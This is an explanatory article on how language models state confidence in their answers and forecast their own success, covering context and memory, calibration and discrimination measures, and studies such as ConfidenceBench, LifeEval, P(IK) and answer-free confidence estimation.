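# Stated confidence and self-prediction in language models that cannot see their earlier answers

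## What a language model can see when it is asked about its own answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People mostly use such models to get answers, and they often want to know how far to trust those answers. They may ask how sure the model is, whether it could answer a harder question of the same kind, or what it would reply on another day. Psychologists study such judgements in humans as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking, and since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have studied them in language models. This matters in practice because, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, models increasingly act as advisers, and users can rely on them sensibly only if they can judge from a model's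 stated confidence when its advice is dependable.

Some studies conclude that models recognise the limits of what they know, and others conclude that they do not. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of this disagreement to differences in how researchers measure confidence. Studies also differ in what text the model is given when it is asked about its answers. A person remembers answering a question a minute ago, but a language model has only the text it is reading, which contains its earlier answer only if the software is set up to include it.

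### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. From the tokens it has received, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole procedure as a function, f(p) → a, in which the model f turns a prompt p into an answer a.

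A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. It contains the user's question, any developer instructions the user can't see, the conversation so far, and the part of the answer the model has already produced. A session is one run of a model, starting from an empty context. Nothing passes from one session to the next unless someone copies the text over.

Two sessions that begin with the same question can end in different answers because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. If the model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3 as the first token of its answer, about three runs in ten will start with B. The chosen token joins the context and changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two runs can diverge in the first line and stay different to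 the end.

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly probability is spread across the tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the two tokens keep their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0.5, these become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.84 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the software draws A almost every time.

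Researchers have often relied on the temperature setting to measure how consistently a model answers. Fourteen of Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, according to *Thinking*, the company's documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026. Researchers who study those models can't use temperature to control how much the answers vary, and have to run the same question many times to measure the variation.

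### What survives the end of a session

A model's weights remain after a session ends. These are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set by training and determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Using the model does not change them, as van Duijn and colleagues stress, so the model keeps no record of its answer or of any reasoning it wrote before answering. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between reading the context and producing its probabilities, are also lost. The user or the developer may keep a transcript, but it has no effect on the model until someone puts it back into a context.

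A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it is given. Restoring the complete text of a session therefore restores almost all the information the model had at that point. If only the final answer is restored, the working that led to it is missing, and the model has to reconstruct or guess the basis for its answer.

Even when a session contains no text from earlier ones, the model runs on the same weights. If it named Canberra as the capital of Australia yesterday, it will very probably do so again today, without any record of yesterday's answer. The shared weights make it possible for a model to forecast its own answers, so a correct forecast is not evidence of memory.

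Users of chatbots seldom notice any of this, because the software sends the conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, documentation from October 2025, describes the input for each turn as the whole previous conversation plus the current message. Google's servers can do this for the developer. In the July 2026 version of Google's *Interactions API*, the server stores the history by default, and developers can switch this off. Conversations do not change the weights, with one slow exception. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned that setting off. Text from a session can then affect the weights of a later model, but this is very different from remembering an answer.

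### Whether reasoning carries over to the next turn

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Until recently, this reasoning was mostly unavailable to the model in the next turn, when a user might ask how confident it was. In October 2025 Anthropic's service removed earlier reasoning from the context. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described the same practice for GPT-5.5, with the service keeping the questions and answers but discarding the reasoning.

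The defaults have changed for newer models. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. For older Claude models, it keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. According to OpenAI's current guide, GPT-5.6 models read the available reasoning from earlier turns by default, and models released before them do not. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini models began using earlier reasoning with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as long as the developer's code sends back the encrypted signatures that represent it.

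Some form of that condition applies to all three companies. OpenAI's setting has no effect unless the new request has access to the earlier response items, and reasoning cannot pass from one model family to another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes which Claude models can read reasoning from which others. When a model cannot read the earlier reasoning, the service drops it and the model answers anyway, with no error message.

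A script that asked an older Claude or GPT model for its confidence in a second turn showed the model its answer but not its reasoning. The same script may show a newer model both, so a change in the quality of the stated confidence could come from the extra text rather than from a better model. Experimenters cannot tell which by reading the reasoning, because Anthropic and OpenAI release at most summaries of it.

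Hiding an answer also takes more care than it used to. If an experimenter deletes the answer but sends back the reasoning, the model can usually still see the answer, because the reasoning contains it. On recent Claude models, changing an earlier message also makes all the reasoning after that message unusable, and the request may fail.

### What memory features restore

ChatGPT and Claude both have a feature their makers call memory, which puts selected text from earlier conversations into the context of a new one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's version developed. It began in April 2024 with saved memories, short notes that the system wrote during a conversation, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called "dreaming", that reviews past chats and writes an up-to-date description of the user. In 2026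 it built a new memory system on top of that process.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, and that ChatGPT looks for past material only when it is likely to improve a response. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory saves individual topics as the user chats. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations and bring relevant passages into the new one, which comes closest to restoring an earlier answer. Most of what the two products carry forward concerns the user (projects, preferences, ways of working), and neither company lists a tally of how often the model's past answers were right.

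Researchers mostly need to switch memory off. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can still use existing ones unless the user selects the unpersonalised option before the conversation starts. A tester who missed that option could wrongly believe a session was fresh.

### The answer in view, not yet given, hidden, or in another session

Studies of confidence and self-prediction place the model in one of four situations. The table compares each with that of a person.

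| Where the answer is | What the model has to go on | What a person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| In view | The question and the answer, and on newer models perhaps the reasoning | The written answer, plus the memory of producing it: the hesitation, the rejected alternatives |
| Not yet given | The question | The question, plus memories of earlier attempts at similar ones |
| Given but hidden | The question, and whatever else the experimenters leave in the conversation | The memory of the answer, which covering the page does not remove |
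| Given in another session | Only what the experimenters supply afresh | Usually some memory of the other occasion |

An experimenter can delete a model's earlier answer from its context instantly and completely. People can't be made to forget an answer on demand, and even after distracting them or waiting some weeks, it is hard to be certain that no trace remains. The experimenter can also restore the model's answer or replace it with a different one and observe what happens to the stated confidence, which is the idea behind an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Repetition is easier too, because a model can answer the same question a thousand times from scratch, while a person asked twice is likely to be influenced by their first reply.

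If experimenters delete a model's answer without trace, the context contains exactly the same text as if the model had not yet answered, so the model's probabilities are also the same. The two cases differ in which answer the researchers check the stated confidence against, which may be a particular one in their files or one the model produces later.

People and language models may also differ more deeply in how they form confidence. In the preprint of their article, Steyvers and Peters describe the common view that human confidence rests on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the internal states that produced the answer. They suggest that language models may not form such a representation unless their architecture includes it or a prompt asks for it. This is a conjecture about mechanism, and stated confidence alone cannot confirm it.

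Researchers also word their questions in different tenses. A prospective question comes before the attempt ("How likely are you to get this right?"). A retrospective question comes after it ("How likely is it that the answer you gave is right?"). A hypothetical question is about an attempt that need not take place in the session ("If someone asked you for the capital of Australia, what would you reply?"). In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish judgements made before, during and after a task.

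A person asked about an earlier attempt can remember making it, but a model whose answer has been deleted from its context has no such record. A retrospective question about that answer is in effect a prospective question in the past tense, because the model has the same information in both cases. If a model gives a forecast and then makes the attempt in the same session, the forecast stays in the context and may influence the answer. Using separate sessions prevents this. It is a further question whether a model that forecasts well has privileged access, meaning that it uses information an outside observer lacks.

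### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Verbalised confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes out. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, which can be read only with access to the model's numerical output.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Steyvers and Peters explain that if a model gives 75% on many questions, its calibration is best when 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The following example uses four imaginary models that each answer six of the same ten questions correctly.

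| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% on five, four of them right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| D | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. With answers grouped by stated confidence, it is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Model A has a single group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B has two groups. It gets four out of five answers right at confidence 0.80 and two out of five right at confidence 0.40, so its ECE is zero.

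AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for chance. For Model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs (four right answers at 80% against three wrong ones at 40%), the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

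The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model A's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 on each of its six right answers and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of its four wrong ones. These sum to 3.30, so its Brier score is 0.33. Model B's squared errors sum to 2.00, so its score is 0.20.

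Models C and D show how much a model's calibration can differ from its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model D's confidence separates them perfectly, yet every answer it gives 95% is wrong. A user who knew this could treat 95% as a warning, but couldn't reinterpret Model C's numbers to find the answers that need checking.

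Ten questions are enough to show how these measures are calculated, but too few to evaluate a model. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time in the long run gets exactly four out of five only about 41% of the time, so small groups can look miscalibrated by chance. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all answers with a confidence between 90% and 100% into one group lowers Model D's ECE from 0.39 to 0.37, though the model hasn't changed. Steyvers and Peters warn that AUROC, like most measures of discrimination, changes with accuracy, so a model can appear better at judging its answers only because more of them are correct.

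GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had a reported AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions, based on its token probabilities. A version of GPT-4.1 mini that researchers had trained to write out its confidence reached 0.83 on trivia questions. The tasks and methods differ, so the two numbers can't be used to rank the models.

### Why "my own answer" is not a single thing

Measures of accuracy need a fixed target, but a model's answer to the same question often changes between runs. The model described earlier answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. Two separate runs both give A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both give B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they match only 58% of the time. A forecast that always names A matches the model's answer 70% of the time.

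Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If it forecasts its answer by working through the question afresh and reporting the result, it will be right in 58% of cases. If it always reports its most frequent answer, it will be right in 70%. It can't do better than that, because the remaining error comes from random sampling, which self-knowledge can't remove. The gap between the two methods narrows as the model's answers become more consistent. With a 95% and 5% split, they are right in 90.5% and 95% of cases.

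A study's result depends on what its researchers count as the model's answer. If a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, a forecast of A will be wrong three times in ten when the researchers compare it with a single run. The same forecast will be right every time if they compare it with the most frequent answer across many runs. They can also ask the model to forecast the whole distribution, in which case the ideal reply is "A with 70%, B with 30%".

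The same difficulty applies to confidence. Suppose A is the correct answer. Before any attempt, or when the answer is hidden, the calibrated estimate of success is 70%. An ideal judge who could see the answer would put the estimate near 100% for A and near zero for B. A model that gives 70% when an answer is hidden and 98% when it can read the same answer may be responding correctly to the available information both times.

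Answer consistency, the share of runs in which a model gives the same reply, is therefore a natural stand-in for confidence. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel in psychology, where one theory is that people's certainty comes from agreement among the candidate answers that come to mind. But consistency measures only how often the model repeats an answer. A model that returns A in 70% of its runs would do so even if B were correct.

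## Confidence stated about an answer still in view

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is of its answer is to ask it in the same session, while the answer is still in context. Most research on verbalised confidence does this, and its results are the baseline for studies that hide the answer or move it to another session.

### How researchers ask

A single prompt usually asks for the answer and the confidence together. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a version that Tian and colleagues wrote in 2023, which asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. The guess comes first in the reply, so the model can read it when it produces the number. Another prompt by Tian and colleagues, described in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), asks for several guesses with a probability for each, so the rival answers are in view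 as well.

Researchers can also ask for confidence in a second turn, after the model has answered. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked for a score between 0 and 100. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) repeats the question, shows the model's choice under the label "Your previous answer", and offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For reasoning models, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a prompt that also includes the model's written reasoning and asks the model to evaluate that reasoning before choosing a class.

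P(True), a related method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), uses a token probability instead of a written number. The researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and records the probability it assigns to the token "True".

### Early results, 2022 to 2025

Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could express calibrated uncertainty in words after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output). *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that without such training, later chat models were often overconfident. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that asking these models for a probability could still give better calibration than reading their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues tested more ways of asking in 2024. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), broad evaluations of this kind found that models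 were systematically overconfident, that the prompt had large effects, and that no method was best everywhere.

Pawitan and Holmes tested three models from 2024. On 250 questions about logical fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, although none of the three models got more than 70% right. As a second test of confidence, they asked the models to reconsider their answers. On questions about causes, Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers after a bare request to reconsider, but 98% when the request followed a confidence question and presented double-checking as routine. The second prompt differed in wording and left the model's high score in the context, so either could explain the change.

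Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the ECE of the token probabilities rose by 0.13. Stated percentages were also worse calibrated after the training.

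### ConfidenceBench

Developers publish little about how well calibrated their current models are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. The evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers.

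ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions concern objects moving in space and a quarter are calculations. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each prompt asks for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

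The table gives the results for six of the models and for one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column, added here for comparison, shows the Brier score each would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. For accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
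| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score on the unrounded figures, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, is far smaller than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ more clearly, although their accuracy is almost the same. Sonnet's stated confidence helps to identify its errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's Brier score is no better than if it had stated the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant confidence. Nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or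 above 80%, and its ECE was 0.344.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser who always states 25%. This guesser's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is harsher than it sounds, because someone who is usually wrong and admits it gets a fairly low Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 falls just short of the guesser, yet its confidence still carries some information about which of its answers are right.

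Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, with the most reasoning.

A good score on these questions may not carry over to others. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a text by its author's age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the best ConfidenceBench score to three decimal places, was more confident when it was wrong. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. The task is narrow, but it shows that a model's confidence can be informative on one kind of question and misleading on another.

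### Answers with a known probability of being right

An ordinary benchmark shows only whether an answer was right. If a model states 70% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, the 70% may still have been reasonable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with LifeEval, a test in which each answer has a known probability of being right.

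The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and must guess the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from the US government's life tables. For each age within the margin, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the results. They can make the question harder by narrowing the margin without changing anything else.

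With a margin of one year, the 11 models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than difficulty does, so people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Across all six question sets in the study, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but a single measure of overconfidence like this depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

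The averages also hide a large difference between two kinds of model.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence when difficulty rises by 10 points | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

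For Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, the last figure was 10 points, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is better evidence about the value of reasoning than about the newest systems.

The life tables are public, and some models may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues used a language model to check the written reasoning for figures from the tables. They found strong signs of them in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and half of OpenAI o3's. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong signs in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorised tables cannot explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

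### Reasoning models that are rarely unsure

Reasoning does not guarantee good calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small open models mathematics questions and collected ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

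One of the three, Qwen3-8B, got 59% of answers right on eight sets of mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.72. On eight sets of more general questions, its accuracy fell to 45%, its ECE rose to 0.47 and its AUROC fell to 0.66. The model's stated confidence was far too high, but the small differences in it still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Methods such as ConfTuner train models to state their confidence more accurately.

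Model size may explain part of the contrast with LifeEval, where most of the reasoning models were much larger. The tasks also differ, because in LifeEval the difficulty is clear from the question: a margin of one year is harder to hit than a margin of 20. A model that has made a mistake in a long calculation has to find the mistake, or at least detect that something is wrong, before it has a reason to lower its confidence.

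### Asking about effort or ability instead

Other self-ratings may be more useful than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales included confidence, the effort the task took, the model's ability to do it, and emotional qualities such as pleasantness. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

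Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC that was higher than confidence's by an average of 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. These averages overstate the advantage over confidence, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings, including confidence, after seeing the results. Still, effort was most often the best rating, and adding it to confidence improved predictions. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability did better when the model mainly had to recall a fact. This makes sense, since a wrong fact takes no more effort to produce than a right one.

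The ratings also helped in a test where models could decline to answer. Of the questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to answer, it got 35.2% right when it considered its confidence first and 39.4% right when it considered the effort involved. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved with either.

A model may rate a task as effortful only because it has learned that such tasks are hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They found that the ratings still predicted success after controlling for text length and outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which a fixed impression of the task would not explain. But a model could produce both results without monitoring its own work, since it could also learn what models of its size tend to find hard.

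### Judging the text or reporting on itself

A model that can see its answer may assess it the way a teacher spots doubtful answers in a stranger's exam, so a good result does not show that the model is reporting information it had when it answered. In LifeEval, for example, the chance that a guess is right depends only on the guess, the question and the life tables, so a statistician who had never used a language model could calculate it exactly.

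Kim and Kang tested models' confidence in supplied answers by placing an answer in the model's reply, as if the model had just written it, and letting the model add only the probability that it was correct. When they supplied the model's own earlier answer, its confidence changed by no more than 0.022 on average in any of 20 combinations of model and question set, so the text was enough to reproduce nearly the same number. But the confidence of these models, all small and open, was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Correct reference answers got only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points.

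Models also state higher confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average for the six open models and 11 points higher for GPT-5.2. The researchers inserted every option for each question in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore comes from the answer's place in the conversation, not from any record of having worked the answer out. Calibration generally improved when the answer was presented as the user's.

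When a model can see its earlier reasoning as well as its answer, that reasoning can mislead it much as it misleads other readers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models judging answers they had just given with the same models acting as outside judges, and found a similar pattern of verdicts in both roles. This does not rule out privileged access, because an outside judge with the same weights has the same knowledge and blind spots. A comparison with a different model reading the same text would be more informative.

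Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to correctness because it reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then showed them the answer again and let them either give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence chosen from ten verbal classes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. The AUROC for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer was typically about 0.13 higher. Token probabilities in these models showed no consistent gap. Measurements inside two of the models also suggested that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness, and four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

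When a model rates its confidence with its answer still in view, researchers cannot easily tell whether a high number reflects an easy question, a convincing answer or a tendency to stick with what is already written. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation removes the answer's influence by asking for confidence in a session that contains only the question.

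## Asking for confidence in one session and the answer in another

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation is one of several methods that use paired tasks. Researchers ask a model for a forecast in one session and for the answer in another, then compare the two. A program can use such forecasts to decide whether to attempt a task or pass it to a stronger model.

### How a paired-task experiment works

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, applied the design to short Python programming tasks. In the forecast session, the model reads a task and an instruction not to solve it. According to the prompt, the model may have to solve the problem later, and failing would then be a very costly mistake. The model must reply with only a percentage for its chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

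In the answering session, the model gets the same task with an ordinary instruction to write the function. It doesn't see its forecast or the warning. The researchers check whether the code works and pair the result with the model's forecast for that task, for example "80%, failed".

The two sessions must have the same conditions as well as the same wording. If a model forecasts its success without reasoning but is allowed to reason when it answers, a low forecast may have been sensible even if the model then succeeds.

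Researchers calculate the Brier score, ECE and AUROC from the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, just as they do for confidence in a visible answer. Many also report overconfidence, which is the mean forecast minus the share of tasks solved. A model that forecasts 80% on average and solves 55% of the tasks is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

Every attempt at a task begins from the same text, so a forecast of this kind, made before the first step, can't distinguish a run that will succeed from one that will fail. It can still rank different tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two abilities because a single AUROC can mix recognising easy tasks with recognising that a particular attempt is going well.

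### Why one answering run is not enough

Suppose a model solves a task in 70% of its runs and forecasts 70%, which is the best possible forecast. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 if the answering run succeeds and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails, so the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

For a forecast f and a true success rate p, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is noise from random variation between runs. This noise is largest, at 0.25, for tasks the model solves half the time, and zero for tasks it always or never solves.

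A single run can easily give the worse of two forecasts the better score. If a model succeeds at a task 70% of the time, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, while a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 (lower is better). But whenever the run succeeds, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09, so the worse forecast gets the better score seven times in ten. Over 100 such tasks, the 90% forecaster would get the better total score only about once in a hundred tests. One run per task is enough to assess a model's forecasts as a whole on a large benchmark, but it provides very little evidence about any one forecast.

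Researchers have to run the answering session many times to judge the forecast for an individual task. Even with 30 runs, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to show whether a forecast of 70% or 75% is more accurate.

The same noise limits AUROC. If half the tasks have a true success rate of 80% and the other half 40%, a forecaster who knows both rates exactly gets an AUROC of only 0.71. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests add more noise. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives the example of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 38.6% right, where guessing would give 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 18.1% of the answers, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No confidence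 measure based on the model's own output could then have an AUROC above 0.735. A measure based on answer consistency had an AUROC of 0.605, which is low even compared with 0.735 instead of 1.

### P(IK), a trained forecast

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Models estimate P(IK) from the question alone, whereas they need a proposed answer to estimate P(True).

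The researchers collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, at temperature 1. For a question with 20 right answers, they put 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They then gave the model a small extra output that produces a number instead of text, and trained the whole model so that this number predicted the labels. The ideal output for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. The training target is therefore a success rate over many runs, which is much less noisy than a single result.

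The table shows how well their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (weights), did on five kinds of question. The second version trained on the first four kinds. Neither version trained on the mathematics word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four kinds: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
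| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new kinds of question better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were mostly too low. On passage completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly every item, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

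P(IK) also changed with the context. The model gave 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although its training had included no such articles.

A high success rate does not always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with this example. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three times in four by naming a number at random.

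P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same design, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could, but only by 5.5 and 6.8 points. The estimate contained some information specific to the model, though apparently not much.

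Chatbot users cannot get P(IK) by asking, because it comes from the extra output. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to write its confidence as a percentage. They dropped this version when early experiments showed no major gains on new kinds of questions, but thought it was worth revisiting.

### Answer-Free Confidence Estimation

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) obtained forecasts in words, without any training. Its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), follows a psychology experiment in which people estimated their scores on short quizzes. One prompt contains ten questions and asks how many the model can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. A separate prompt contains the same questions and asks only for the answer letters. The researchers treat an estimate of seven as 70% confidence and compare it with the share of questions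 the model got right.

The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. High-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and expert questions came from GPQA, a harder set written by people who have a PhD or are working towards one. The table compares AFCE with two methods in which the model gives its answers and confidence together. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of subject and level.

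| Average ECE | One question, answer and confidence together | Ten questions, answers and estimate together | Ten questions, estimate separate (AFCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

In the paper's summary, GPT-4o's average falls from 33.2% to 13.8%, but the results for individual subjects show that these averages are Claude 3 Sonnet's and that the summary swapped the two models.

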